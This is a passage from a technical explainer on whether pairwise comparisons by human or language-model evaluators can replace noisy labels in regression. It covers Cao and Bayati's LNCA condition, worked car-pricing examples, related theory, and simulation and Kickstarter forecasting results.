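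Searching one coordinate at a time is an older idea. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) uses it to minimise a function when one can only find out which of two points has the lower value, and *Parallel Distributed Block Coordinate Descent Methods based on Pairwise Comparison Oracle* (2014) develops a parallel version.

For the car, this plan has a practical problem. Suppose range is worth $60 a mile and safety $2,000 a star, but the current model values a star at only $1,000. The manager looks at a car with 300 miles of range and five stars, for which these two attributes are worth $28,000. The developer varies only the weight on range, and the model's total is right when that weight is

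$$\frac{28{,}000 - 5 \times 1{,}000}{300} \approx \$77 \text{ a mile.}$$

So even a manager who made no errors would lead the search to the wrong weight. The manager could isolate range only by pricing a car whose other attributes are all zero, and no such car exists.

Cao and Bayati's *active comparison selection* avoids this by refining predictions instead of weights. The developer picks $s$ real cars and runs one search for the price of each, holding the car fixed. The developer can then work out $s$ weights from the $s$ prices, as long as no car's attributes are a linear combination of the others'.

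In a model with only two attributes, range in hundreds of miles and safety in stars, Car A has 300 miles of range and one star, so its features are $(3, 1)$. Car B has 100 miles and three stars, or $(1, 3)$. If the true weights are $6,000 per hundred miles and $1,000 per star, the searches should find prices of $19,000 for Car A and $9,000 for Car B.

The developer then recovers the weights with the *Gram-Schmidt process*, which turns the cars' features into directions at right angles to each other. It keeps $(3, 1)$ and subtracts 0.6 times it from $(1, 3)$, which leaves $(-0.8, 2.4)$. The price of car A fixes how far the weights extend along $(3, 1)$. After allowing for that, the price of car B fixes how far they extend along $(-0.8, 2.4)$:

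$$1{,}900 \times (3, 1) - 375 \times (-0.8, 2.4) = (6{,}000,\ 1{,}000).$$

This is the same as solving two equations in two unknowns. Gram-Schmidt organises the calculation but doesn't make it more accurate, so the accuracy depends on which cars the developer picks. Suppose the search prices one car $200 too high and the other $200 too low:

| Cars | Estimated value of 100 miles | Estimated value of a star |
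|---|---|---|
| A, and B with 100 miles and three stars | $6,100 | $900 |
| A, and a near-copy with 310 miles and one star | $2,000 | $13,200 |

The two cars in the second row differ only by ten miles of range, so the whole estimate of what range is worth rests on a small difference between two uncertain prices. Cao and Bayati bound the problem with

$$\text{error in the weights} \le \frac{\sqrt{s} \times \text{largest error in a price}}{\sigma_{\min}(Z)},$$

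where $Z$ is the table of the chosen cars' features and $\sigma_{\min}(Z)$, its smallest singular value, is the least that the predictions can change, taken together, when the weights change by one unit. It is 2 for the first pair and 0.022 for the second. The number of comparisons grows as $\sigma_{\min}(Z)^{-2\kappa}$, so with $\kappa = 1$ the second pair needs about 8,000 times as many.

Cao and Bayati assume that the available cars include a well-spread set. As with the labels, such a set is easier to arrange with invented cars than with real ones.

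Frazier and colleagues leave open whether probabilistic bisection works in more than one dimension. Cao and Bayati reduce the problem to separate one-dimensional searches and also list a truly multidimensional version as an open question. With this reduction, the second stage in practice amounts to pricing about six cars very accurately.

### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question helps only if the repeated answers are independent. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* assumes they are, so the majority answer is almost certainly right if the question is repeated enough times. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025) assumes instead that the same comparison always gives the same result, so repeating it reveals nothing new. A single manager is much closer to the second case, because someone who misreads a car's range will probably misread it again.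 Cao and Bayati's proofs nevertheless assume that the answers to a repeated question are independent, given everything that came before.

The power-one test handles persistent errors badly because consistent answers pass it whether or not they are accurate. If a manager repeats the same answer ten times, the tally reaches the boundary and the test counts the direction as at least 95% certain. But if the answer had a 60% chance of being right the first time, it still has a 60% chance after ten repeats. If the manager is convinced that a $43,000 car is worth $46,000, the search settles on $46,000 after about a hundred answers, with no sign of an error.

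A language model can have the same problem. Cao and Bayati write that their analysis applies unchanged when a model replaces the human evaluator, but repeating a prompt adds no information if the model gives the same reply each time. Their crowdfunding experiment uses a new batch of projects for every comparison, which should make identical mistakes less common. However, the guarantee for active comparison selection requires the case to stay fixed throughout a search.

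The simplest solution is to ask a different person each time the algorithm repeats a question. If each person picks the prediction closer to their own estimate of the price, the search finds the median estimate, because half of the answers there are "higher". Suppose the estimates are normally distributed around the true price with a standard deviation of $4,000. With twenty managers, the median has a standard error of about $1,100, however many times the algorithm asks each of them. For the median to be within $500 of the true price with 95% confidence, the manufacturer needs about 390 managers. The bisection algorithm needs thousands of independent answers, because it repeats each question many times. Few manufacturers have that many managers who know the market. They do have that many buyers, but the comparisons were supposed to improve on the buyers' noisy answers.

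## The condition under which comparisons save data

To get its six weights to within $500, the manufacturer can keep buying labels. Or it can stop once Lasso has found the six features and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons. Cao and Bayati add up the cost of the second plan in their Theorem 5. For the combined error of all the weights, and leaving out logarithms, the number of labels and comparisons is of order

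$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{s}{\mu_a^2} + \frac{s^{1+\kappa}}{c^2\,\varepsilon^{2\kappa}}.$$

The first term is the number of labels used to find the features, where $\beta$ is the smallest weight that matters. The other two terms count comparisons. The evaluator's margin (the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones) is at least $\mu_a$ far from the truth. Close to the truth, the evaluator's advantage over chance at a distance $r$ is at least $c\,r^\kappa$.

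Only the last term grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Pure supervised learning needs about $\sigma^2 s/\varepsilon^2$ labels, so for a small enough $\varepsilon$ the two-stage method needs less data when

$$\frac{s^{1+\kappa}}{\varepsilon^{2\kappa}} \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2 s}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{s^{\kappa}} \gtrsim \varepsilon^{2-2\kappa}.$$

This is the LNCA condition (Cao and Bayati's Proposition 2), and its left side is the LNCA ratio. The curly signs allow for an unknown constant factor, which, importantly, also absorbs the constant $c$.

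A simpler version keeps the constant. Each of the $s$ weights has to be within $\varepsilon/\sqrt{s}$ of its true value. If the evaluator's margin at that distance is $\mu$, detecting it takes about $1/\mu^2$ answers per weight, or $s/\mu^2$ in total. That is less than $\sigma^2 s/\varepsilon^2$ when

$$\mu > \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}.$$

With a $\sigma$ of $10,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of $500, the margin has to be above 0.05. So managers must be right more than 52.5% of the time when the question is $204 from the true weight. (Weights are again in dollars per standard deviation of the attribute.)

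The three managers from earlier were all right 60% of the time at a distance of $1,000, but their accuracy fell at different speeds. This is what they would cost, with the rule of thumb's 780 labels for finding the features included in the totals:

| | Comparisons for $500 | Total for $500 | Comparisons for $100 | Total for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 0$ | 150 | 930 | 150 | 930 |
| $\kappa = 1/2$ | 735 | 1,515 | 3,670 | 4,450 |
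| $\kappa = 1$ | 3,600 | 4,380 | 90,000 | 90,780 |
| Labels only | | 2,400 | | 60,000 |

These are rates without logarithms, so they flatter the comparisons, and the $\kappa = 0$ row would in fact grow slowly.

When $\kappa$ is below 1, the advantage of comparisons grows as the required precision tightens, because the number of labels divided by the number of comparisons is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(2-2\kappa)}$. The right side of the LNCA condition therefore shrinks to zero, so any fixed $\sigma$ and $s$ eventually satisfy it. For the manager with $\kappa = 1/2$, comparisons start to save data when the required precision is finer than about $1,600 if the features are already known, or $670 if the manufacturer also has to pay for the 780 labels.

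When $\kappa = 1$, the ratio of comparisons to labels does not depend on precision. The third manager needs one and a half times as many comparisons as labels, whether the precision is $500, $100 or any other amount. A smooth model of the evaluator gives $\kappa = 1$, so this is the row to plan for.

### Noisier labels also make the first stage dearer

More label noise does not always make comparisons worthwhile, because it also raises the number of labels needed to find the features. If $\sigma$ doubles to $20,000, pure supervised learning needs 9,600 labels for a precision of $500. The third manager still needs 3,600 comparisons, but finding the features now takes 3,130 labels instead of 780. The total of 6,730 is lower than 9,600, so comparisons have become the better choice, though by less than the LNCA ratio suggests.

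Noise multiplies both label requirements by the same factor, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. By the rule of thumb, even free and perfect comparisons can't save anything unless

$$\frac{8\sigma^2\log d}{\beta^2} < \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \varepsilon < \beta\sqrt{\frac{s}{8\log d}}.$$

Comparisons save data only when the required precision $\varepsilon$ is small relative to the smallest weight $\beta$. For the car, whose smallest weight is $2,000, $\varepsilon$ must be below about $880.

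The manufacturer can skip the first stage if it already knows which features matter. Cao and Bayati point out that the comparisons still work when the task changes, as long as the same features matter. For example, if last year's survey showed which six attributes affect the price, and tastes have since changed, the manufacturer can still use the old labels to choose which attributes to ask about, though not to estimate this year's weights.

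Cao and Bayati also let the developer use more labels to narrow the starting intervals. Their calculation starts each search within $\beta$ of the first-stage estimate, and they suggest choosing the width that minimises the total cost. For the third manager, a narrower interval is not worthwhile. Halving it would take about 2,300 more labels and save only one or two query points per weight, and those points are far from the truth, where the manager answers most reliably. A narrower interval would make more sense for an evaluator who finds two badly wrong predictions equally absurd.

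### Where the factor $s^\kappa$ comes from

A survey answer about a whole car gives information about all six weights at once. With $n$ labels, each weight has a squared error of about $\sigma^2/n$, so the combined squared error is $s\sigma^2/n$. The searches in Theorem 5 refine one weight at a time. When $\kappa$ is 1, both methods need a factor of $s$ more data for the tighter precision per weight, and the comparisons need a second factor of $s$ because an answer about one weight doesn't help with the others. With twelve relevant attributes instead of six, the third manager would need three times as many comparisons as labels.

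This handicap belongs to the method of asking. In active comparison selection, the manager judges prices of whole cars, and the number of comparisons is proportional to

$$\frac{s^{1+\kappa}}{\sigma_{\min}(Z)^{2\kappa}\,\varepsilon^{2\kappa}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(Z)$ measures how well the chosen cars separate the weights. Suppose the manufacturer invents cars with every attribute one standard deviation above or below average, in balanced combinations. Then $\sigma_{\min}(Z)$ is $\sqrt{s}$, and the factor $s^\kappa$ cancels. No perfectly balanced set of six cars exists for six attributes, but a nearly balanced one, in which each car has one attribute at its average, cuts the third manager's 3,600 comparisons to 720. With the labels for finding the features, the total is then 1,500, and the manager who was too expensive in the table is now worth hiring.

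This assumes that the manager judges invented cars as accurately as familiar ones. With real cars, whose attributes are correlated, $\sigma_{\min}(Z)$ can be far below 1, and more comparisons are then needed than the LNCA condition implies. The number of features is only a rough guide to how many are needed, and the choice of cars can matter more.

### What the LNCA ratio leaves out

For $\kappa = 1$, Cao and Bayati's condition becomes $\sigma^2 \gtrsim s$. In the car example, with prices in dollars, $\sigma^2$ is 100 million and $s$ is 6, so the condition holds easily. If the manufacturer records prices in units of $100,000, with the same buyers and managers, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, so the condition fails.

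The missing quantity is the evaluator's reliability. Under absolute error, a manager with expertise scale $\gamma$ has a margin of about $r/\gamma$ at a small distance $r$. Searching for $s$ weights one at a time then takes about $s^2\gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, and the condition becomes

$$\sigma^2 > s\,\gamma^2.$$

Both sides are now in squared dollars, so the choice of unit no longer matters. For six weights and a $\gamma$ of $5,000, which is roughly the third manager, label noise has to exceed about $12,200. With balanced cars, the condition is close to $\sigma > \gamma$. (The constant that Cao and Bayati use in their proofs is more cautious and would multiply the right side by about 7.7.)

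Their dot-counting study shows how much difference this makes. They put the estimates $\sigma = 29.7$ and $\kappa = 0.33$ into the LNCA ratio and conclude that the task is "well inside" the region where comparisons are more efficient. Without the fitted slope, the condition holds for any precision finer than about 155 dots, though the pictures contain only around thirty. The earlier break-even point of 2.7 dots included the slope.

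### Testing the premises

The LNCA condition is a reason to buy comparisons only if all of the following hold:

1. Lasso finds every relevant feature.
2. The evaluator's errors centre on the truth.
3. A comparison costs no more than a label.
4. The alternative is more labels of the same kind, for inputs drawn at random.
5. The missing constants and logarithms are small.

The first stage has to find every attribute, but the manufacturer must choose its size before knowing the smallest weight. Suppose it assumes the smallest weight is $2,000 and stops at 780 labels, but one attribute is worth only $1,000. Lasso then has about an even chance of dropping that attribute, and if it does, no number of comparisons can bring the error below $1,000. If the manufacturer had known the true figure, it would have bought about 3,130 labels. That many labels would be enough to estimate all six weights to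 within about $440, so it wouldn't have needed the comparisons.

**Errors centred on the truth.** The human bias that Cao and Bayati add to their model cancels out because it is the same for both candidates, but the error from a mistaken view of the weights remains. If the managers' shared sense of each weight is off by $300, the searches settle on weights with a combined error of about $730. Pure supervised learning does better after about 1,100 labels, if the label errors average out. When $\kappa$ is below 1, comparisons look best at very fine precision, where a small shared bias also does the most harm.

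In the table, the manufacturer can buy comparisons instead of the 1,620 labels that remain after the first stage. At $500, it breaks even if a comparison by the manager costs as much as 11 labels when $\kappa = 0$, 2.2 labels when $\kappa = 1/2$, and 0.45 labels when $\kappa = 1$. So when $\kappa = 1$, a comparison has to cost less than half as much as a label to save money, unless the manufacturer can use balanced cars.

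Comparisons could plausibly cost that little for some tasks. In *Regression with Comparisons*, Xu, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2018) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to estimate the asking prices of Airbnb listings or to compare listings, and timed both. For the same working time, their methods that combined estimates and comparisons predicted prices significantly more accurately than standard regression on labels. In software engineering, *Comparative Separation* (2026) cites work by Islam and colleagues in which models trained on comparisons matched or beat models trained on story points, the scores teams give to a task's size. The comparisons also took less effort. In both cases, though, people compared two items, not two prices for one item.

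Cao and Bayati advise that when comparisons are cheap, for instance because a language model supplies them, a developer can adopt the two-stage method without knowing the exact LNCA ratio. This is reasonable for random errors, but a low price doesn't help with a missed feature or a shared bias, and thousands of answers from one language model may not be independent.

**Labels drawn at random.** The two-stage method chooses its questions, while the rival has to label whichever cars come up. Letting the rival choose too would make little difference. Xu and colleagues cite a result by Chaudhuri and others that choosing which inputs to label improves a linear model's error by at most a constant factor. The result also closes a gap in Proposition 2, where Cao and Bayati compare upper limits on how much data the two methods need. Comparing upper limits doesn't by itself prove that one method needs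 less data than the other. But learning from labels can't do much better than its upper limit, so the comparison holds apart from constants and logarithms.

When $\kappa$ is 1, though, comparisons can also reduce the data needed by only a constant factor. A manufacturer that writes its own survey can describe cars that vary twice as much as the ones on sale, and if respondents price them as accurately as real cars, it needs only a quarter of the labels. It could also ask different people. A manager who can compare two prices can usually name one, and for some managers the named price is more useful than the comparison.

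**Constants and logarithms.** The table assumes about $1/\mu^2$ answers per weight, which is 600 for the third manager at $500. Cao and Bayati's algorithm uses many more. By the same calculation as before, a single query point that stays undecided takes about 64,000 answers at this precision, or 386,000 for six weights. The manufacturer also needs more labels if it wants 95% confidence, but only about 5,000 instead of 2,400. For this algorithm to save data when $\kappa$ is 1, $\sigma^2$ would have to be around fifty times $s\gamma^2$, which means label noise of almost $90,000 on a $43,000 car.

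With $\kappa = 1/2$, comparisons still save data once the precision is fine enough. But the break-even precision moves from $670 to about $30, and reaching $30 takes around 1.5 million answers by either method. A better algorithm would waste fewer answers. The LNCA condition describes what happens at very fine precision, which a manufacturer with a realistic budget may never reach.

### Estimating the condition from a pilot

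Neither $\sigma$ nor $\kappa$ is known in advance, so Cao and Bayati recommend estimating both from a small pilot. The developer can estimate the noise $\sigma$ from the scatter of labels around the first-stage fit or from a small labelled validation set. To estimate $\kappa$, the developer collects some comparisons and fits a curve for how often evaluators are right at different quality gaps. Cao and Bayati compare the LNCA ratio to the signal-to-noise ratio in supervised learning, which is useful even though people rarely know it exactly. They argue that even an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to tell whether comparisons are worthwhile.

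This method can estimate $\sigma$. If the errors are normally distributed, 200 labels are enough to get within about 5%. A few extreme labels make the estimate less certain, and features that Lasso missed inflate it, but the order of magnitude is still easy to get.

Estimating $\kappa$ is much harder. The dot-counting study estimated it with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and reducing that to 0.1 would take about six times as many answers. A small error in $\kappa$ also matters a lot because $\kappa$ appears in an exponent. In the table, raising $\kappa$ from 1/2 to 1 raises the number of comparisons from 735 to 3,600.

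The developer could measure accuracy directly at the distance that matters instead of estimating $\kappa$. For the manufacturer that distance is $204, where the manager with $\kappa = 1/2$ is right 54.5% of the time and the one with $\kappa = 1$ is right 52%. Separating the two by two standard errors takes about 1,600 answers, as many as the labels that comparisons were supposed to replace.

A more basic obstacle is that someone has to know the truth to record whether an answer is right. To ask a question $204 from the truth, they have to know it to well within $204. A manufacturer that knew the weights this precisely would not need a pilot.

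A pilot can rule comparisons out. If managers are right only 55% of the time when two predictions differ in quality by thousands of dollars, they are unlikely to do better when the predictions are closer. Good accuracy on easy questions is much weaker evidence for using comparisons, because it doesn't show how fast accuracy falls as the questions get harder.

### Labels and comparisons in classification

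In classification, each label is one of two classes, such as "sick" or "healthy". Xu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2017), study a learner that can ask for a noisy label or ask which of two patients is more likely to be sick. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the patients from least to most likely to be sick, using comparisons.
2. Cut the sorted list into small groups.
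3. Find the group where "healthy" turns into "sick" by binary search, labelling a few patients from each group it tests and taking the majority.

Every patient above that point then counts as sick and every patient below it as healthy. An existing learning algorithm trains on these inferred labels and decides which patients to ask about next.

Because the comparisons do the sorting, labels only have to locate a single threshold. The number of labels then no longer depends on how many features describe a patient. How many the threshold needs depends on an exponent $\alpha$, which is at least 1 and is larger when labels near the boundary are closer to coin flips. (The paper writes it as $\kappa$, but it has nothing to do with the accuracy-decay exponent.) For a linear rule with $d$ features that may disagree with the best rule on a share $\varepsilon$ of patients, the orders of magnitude are:

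| | Labels | Labels and comparisons together |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | $d\,\varepsilon^{-(2\alpha-2)}$ | $d\,\varepsilon^{-(2\alpha-2)}$ |
| With comparisons | $\varepsilon^{-(2\alpha-2)}$ | $\varepsilon^{-(2\alpha-2)} + d$ |

With fifty features, an $\varepsilon$ of 1% and an $\alpha$ of 1.5, comparisons reduce the rate from 50 × 100 = 5,000 labels to 100 labels plus 50 comparisons, a sum instead of a product. When $\alpha$ is 1, the total is of order $d$ with or without comparisons, so comparisons save money only if they are cheaper than labels.

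Xu and colleagues also prove that the number of labels can't fall below the number needed to set a threshold. If every patient were slightly sicker, the comparisons would come out the same, so only labels can show where sickness begins. Cao and Bayati's method instead needs labels to find the features.

The two theories differ most in what they assume about wrong comparisons. Cao and Bayati allow an evaluator who is right only 51% of the time, because they assume that errors are independent and so can be removed by repetition. Xu and colleagues allow errors in any pattern, including ones that persist despite repetition. If the evaluator ranks a healthy patient above a sick one in a share $\nu$ of random pairs, the best threshold on that ranking can still misclassify a share $\sqrt{\nu}$ of patients. For example, if one pair in a hundred is misranked this way, one patient in ten can be misclassified.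 To guarantee an error of at most 1%, the evaluator can misrank no more than one pair in 10,000. Real evaluators fall somewhere between these two assumptions, and the number of comparisons needed depends heavily on where.

### Combining both kinds of data in regression

The 2018 paper by Xu and colleagues extends the idea to predicting numbers. An evaluator says which of two cars is worth more, so each answer shows on which side of a line the weights must lie. Enough answers reveal the direction of the list of weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other. They can't reveal the scale, because doubling every weight leaves every comparison unchanged. A few labels supply it:

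$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_i \langle \hat v, X_i\rangle\, Y_i}{\sum_i \langle \hat v, X_i\rangle^2},$$

where $\hat v$ is the estimated direction, with length 1, and $\hat r$ is the scale. The final weights are $\hat r\,\hat v$.

Labels then have one number to estimate instead of $s$ or $d$. If the direction is right, the manufacturer needs about $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, or 400 for a precision of $500 instead of 2,400. It doesn't need Lasso either, because the method works without assuming that most weights are zero. With $m$ labels, $n$ well-chosen comparisons and an evaluator who makes hardly any mistakes, the squared error is of order

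$$\frac{1}{m} + e^{-n/d},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the learner can't choose the comparisons, the second term becomes $d/n$. That is manageable for fifty attributes and expensive for ten thousand, where a first stage that selects features would help again.

This reverses Cao and Bayati's order, using comparisons to narrow down the weights and then labels to finish estimating them. Managers also don't have to think in dollars. But an evaluator who misorders a share $\nu$ of pairs adds an error term of order $\nu^2$ that doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose car prices have a standard deviation of $10,000, the attributes are independent and normally distributed, and the managers share slightly wrong weights that misorder one pair in ten. Their weights then point 18 degrees away from the true ones, and the predictions stay about $3,100 off however many comparisons and labels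 the manufacturer buys.

Xu and colleagues also treat the case where price is an unknown smooth function of the attributes rather than a weighted sum. They rank all the items, adjust the noisy labels so that they rise along the ranking, and give each unlabelled item the value of the nearest labelled one below it. With ten attributes, cutting the squared error to a tenth using labels alone takes about a million times as many labels. With a perfect ranking, it takes about 32 times as many labels, but also 100,000 times as many ranked items.

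When a ranking may be unreliable, they suggest fitting the model with and without it and keeping whichever version better predicts held-out labels. They prove that the chosen version is nearly as good as the better of the two. A developer could apply the same check to the two-stage method without estimating $\kappa$, but the check requires many held-out labels when the labels are very noisy. With a $\sigma$ of $10,000, telling a correct model from one that is typically $1,000 off takes about 1,600 held-out labels.

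## Tests with a fixed budget: simulations and crowdfunding forecasts

Cao and Bayati test the two-stage method on simulated data and on real crowdfunding campaigns. In both tests they compare it with purely supervised learning, which uses as many labels as the two-stage method uses labels and comparisons combined. The crowdfunding data satisfy few of the theory's assumptions. The simulations satisfy nearly all of them, so they mainly show how much the constants missing from the theory matter.

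### Simulations with a made-to-order evaluator

The simulated model has 100 possible features, ten of which matter. Cao and Bayati draw the ten weights from a uniform distribution and give the evaluator an expertise scale $\gamma$ of 1. They set the quality gap to exactly $r^\kappa$, where $r$ is the distance from the query point to the true weight, and vary the accuracy-decay exponent $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.95. Lasso selects the features using a number of labels proportional to $\sigma^2\log d$, and the evaluator then refines each weight to a target precision of 0.1. Pure supervised learning gets the same total number of answers, all of them labels. Cao and Bayati run each setting 30 times and report the median ratio of the two methods' errors.

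Comparisons win when $\kappa$ is small, and the range over which they win widens with the label noise $\sigma$. To see what the LNCA condition would have predicted, we can set its unknown constant to 1. An error of 0.1 in each of ten weights is a combined error of $0.1\sqrt{10}$, so $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.1 and the condition becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{10^\kappa} \ge 0.1^{\,1-\kappa}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \kappa \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \log_{10}\sigma.$$

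The last column of the table uses the simpler condition from the previous section, which requires the evaluator's margin to exceed $\varepsilon/\sigma$. This version includes $\gamma$.

| Label noise $\sigma$ | Comparisons win up to $\kappa$ of about | LNCA condition without constants | Margin above $\varepsilon/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | every $\kappa$ up to 1 | 0.90 |

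The LNCA condition puts the three cases in the right order, but it is too favourable to comparisons every time. Including the evaluator's reliability removes the whole discrepancy at the lowest noise level and less than half of it at the highest. (The appendix calls 1, 2 and 5 variances, although $\sigma$ is a standard deviation elsewhere in the paper. If they really are variances, the LNCA condition gives 0.5, 0.65 and 0.85, which is still too high, and the last column becomes 0.18, 0.34 and 0.55, which is close.)

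The last column probably fits better than it should, because two effects work in opposite directions. The bisection algorithm wastes many answers, which the margin condition doesn't account for, but its searches also tend to end well inside the permitted error.

Cao and Bayati also vary $\gamma$, with $\sigma$ at 2. Comparisons do better up to a $\kappa$ of about 0.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.8, but only up to about 0.3 when $\gamma$ is 1.1. The LNCA ratio doesn't contain $\gamma$, so it predicts a threshold of 0.8 in both cases. It correctly predicts that comparisons do worse as more features matter, since each weight needs its own search. The predicted threshold falls from 0.8 with ten relevant features to 0.65 with twenty and 0.45 with fifty, and the thresholds in the simulations fall too.

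The simulations stop just short of $\kappa = 1$, the value implied by smooth models of an evaluator. In all three noise settings, comparisons already lose at values of $\kappa$ well below 1. If the thresholds kept rising at the same rate, $\sigma$ would need to be around 17 for comparisons to win at $\kappa = 1$. At that noise level, with weights between 0 and 1 and features with a standard deviation of 1, the features would explain about 1% of the variation in the labels.

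The first stage is also easier than it looks. If the weights lie between 0 and 1, the smallest of the ten is about 0.09 on average. Lasso could easily miss a feature with a weight that small. Missing a feature is the only mistake that comparisons can't correct, but here it would add less than the permitted error of 0.1.

### Predicting what Kickstarter projects raise

Kickstarter is a website where people pledge money to projects. A project receives the money only if the pledges reach its goal by a deadline. Cao and Bayati use 71,023 finished campaigns launched between January 2024 and April 2026. The model predicts the logarithm of the money pledged divided by the goal, using 9,828 features. About 7,000 of them record words in the title and description. The others include the goal, the category, the country, and share prices and interest rates on the launch date.

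Cao and Bayati drop campaigns that raised less than 1% of their goal or more than 100 times their goal. This makes the task a little artificial, because nobody can know on launch day which campaigns to drop.

Pure supervised learning uses the whole budget for labels, which here are the outcomes of past campaigns. The two-stage method uses 90% for labels and 10% for comparisons, so a budget of 100 covers 90 labels and 10 comparisons. The simulated evaluator has its own forecasting model, which Cao and Bayati call its *belief*. It prefers whichever candidate model is closer to that belief, with some random error.

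The accuracy measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, calculated on 14,205 campaigns held out from both methods. Always predicting the average scores about 0, and a model that does worse scores below 0. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions, with an evaluator who makes almost no random errors ($\gamma = 0.01$). The last column estimates by interpolation how many labels one comparison replaced.

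| Total budget | Pure supervised learning | Two-stage method | One comparison is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | 6 labels |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 3.4 labels |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 1.8 labels |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 1 label |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.6 labels |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.2 labels |

The gains at the two smallest budgets are statistically significant. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.047 to 0.094 at 100 queries and 0.014 to 0.050 at 150. From 200 queries on, the intervals include zero, so the loss at 500 could be due to chance.

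The gain is modest in practice. At 100 queries, ten comparisons turn a model that is slightly worse than predicting the average into one that explains 6% of the variation. Supervised learning alone does equally well with 50 more labels.

The split between labels and comparisons also affects the result, but Cao and Bayati report only a 90/10 split. At 100 queries, a comparison is worth six labels, so the two-stage method would probably have done better with more than ten comparisons. At 500 queries, it would have done better with none. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) optimises the split of a fixed annotation budget and finds that comparisons should be included only if they provide enough information for their cost.

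### An evaluator who has seen 56,818 outcomes

The evaluator's belief is a Lasso model that Cao and Bayati train on all 56,818 training campaigns. It scores 0.459 on the test campaigns, far above anything in the table. At the smallest budget, the model being improved has 90 labels, while the evaluator's belief was trained on more than 600 times as many. The result shows that ten answers from a well-informed evaluator can improve a poorly informed model, but not that comparisons are the best way to use what the evaluator knows.

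The obvious alternative is to ask the evaluator for forecasts. The evaluator's belief is a weighted sum of the features, so its forecasts contain none of the luck that makes real outcomes noisy. Ten forecasts might well be more useful than ten real outcomes, but Cao and Bayati don't test this.

Each comparison also counts as one query, although the evaluator looks at eight campaigns to decide which candidate model fits them better as a group. With a budget of 100, the two-stage method uses 90 labels and 10 comparisons, which involve 80 project-level judgements. If each judgement counted separately, the method would have used 170 queries, and pure supervised learning with 170 labels would score about 0.08, better than the two-stage method's 0.062. Counting eight judgements as one is reasonable for a language model that answers them all in one call, but a person would probably expect more pay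 for reading eight project descriptions than for reading one.

Human evaluators would also have much less information than the belief reflects. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), describes a forecasting tournament on 30 Kickstarter technology projects, held while people were still pledging money so that nobody could know the outcomes. Evaluators read anonymous summaries of two projects and picked the one they expected to raise more. The researchers combined the choices of 346 managers into one ranking and also asked three investors with MBA training to rank all 30 projects.

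| Evaluator | Pairs in the right order | Rank correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, combined | 56% | 0.19 |
| Least accurate investor | 52% | 0.04 |
| Most accurate investor | 67% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model | 79% | 0.74 |

Cao and Bayati's belief has an $R^2$ of 0.459, or a correlation of about 0.68. Choosing between two projects is a different task from choosing between two forecasts for one project, and the margins of error are wide with 30 projects. Still, no human in the tournament came close to 0.68, and the managers' result was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

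The managers did much better at spotting big successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the most accurate investor's picks. Csaszar and colleagues think the managers mostly made mistakes on pairs of mediocre projects. This fits the idea that evaluators are more reliable when the quality gap is large.

Cao and Bayati find that random error hardly matters in their experiment. With a $\gamma$ of 0.25 instead of 0.01, the gain at 100 queries falls only from 0.071 to 0.069. They attribute this to choosing, for each comparison, the eight projects on which the candidates differ most, so that even an erratic evaluator can see which candidate is better. Choosing projects this way is useful for anyone writing the questions, but it only helps against random error. An evaluator with a consistently wrong idea of what makes a project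 succeed will give the wrong answer more reliably when the candidates are far apart.

### Bisection against DPO

To check whether any method could have made the same use of the comparisons, Cao and Bayati replace bisection with a version of DPO. Both methods start from the same first-stage model and get the same number of comparisons from the same simulated evaluator. Instead of choosing each question from the last answer, DPO gets a batch of comparisons between models close to the first-stage one and then adjusts all the selected weights at once to fit the answers. Cao and Bayati also fit DPO to the pairs that bisection had chosen. These are the $R^2$ scores with $\gamma$ at 0.01:

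| Total budget | Pure supervised learning | Bisection | DPO, its own pairs | DPO, bisection's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.009 | 0.062 | −0.019 | 0.042 |
| 150 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.057 | 0.071 |
| 200 | 0.107 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.087 |
| 250 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.067 |
| 300 | 0.176 | 0.170 | 0.157 | 0.111 |
| 500 | 0.249 | 0.234 | 0.218 | 0.183 |

With its own pairs, DPO never performs as well as pure supervised learning. At 100 queries, fitting DPO to bisection's pairs closes about three quarters of the gap between the two methods, so most of bisection's lead comes from the questions it asks. From 200 queries on, DPO does worse with bisection's pairs than with its own. Cao and Bayati explain that bisection asks about one direction at a time, which suits a step-by-step search but provides too little variety for fitting all the weights at once.

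Adaptive questions have a similar advantage in ranking. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares methods for ranking 100 items. A method that picks informative pairs as it goes beats a standard Bradley-Terry fit until the budget exceeds about 17,500 comparisons, more than three times the number of distinct pairs.

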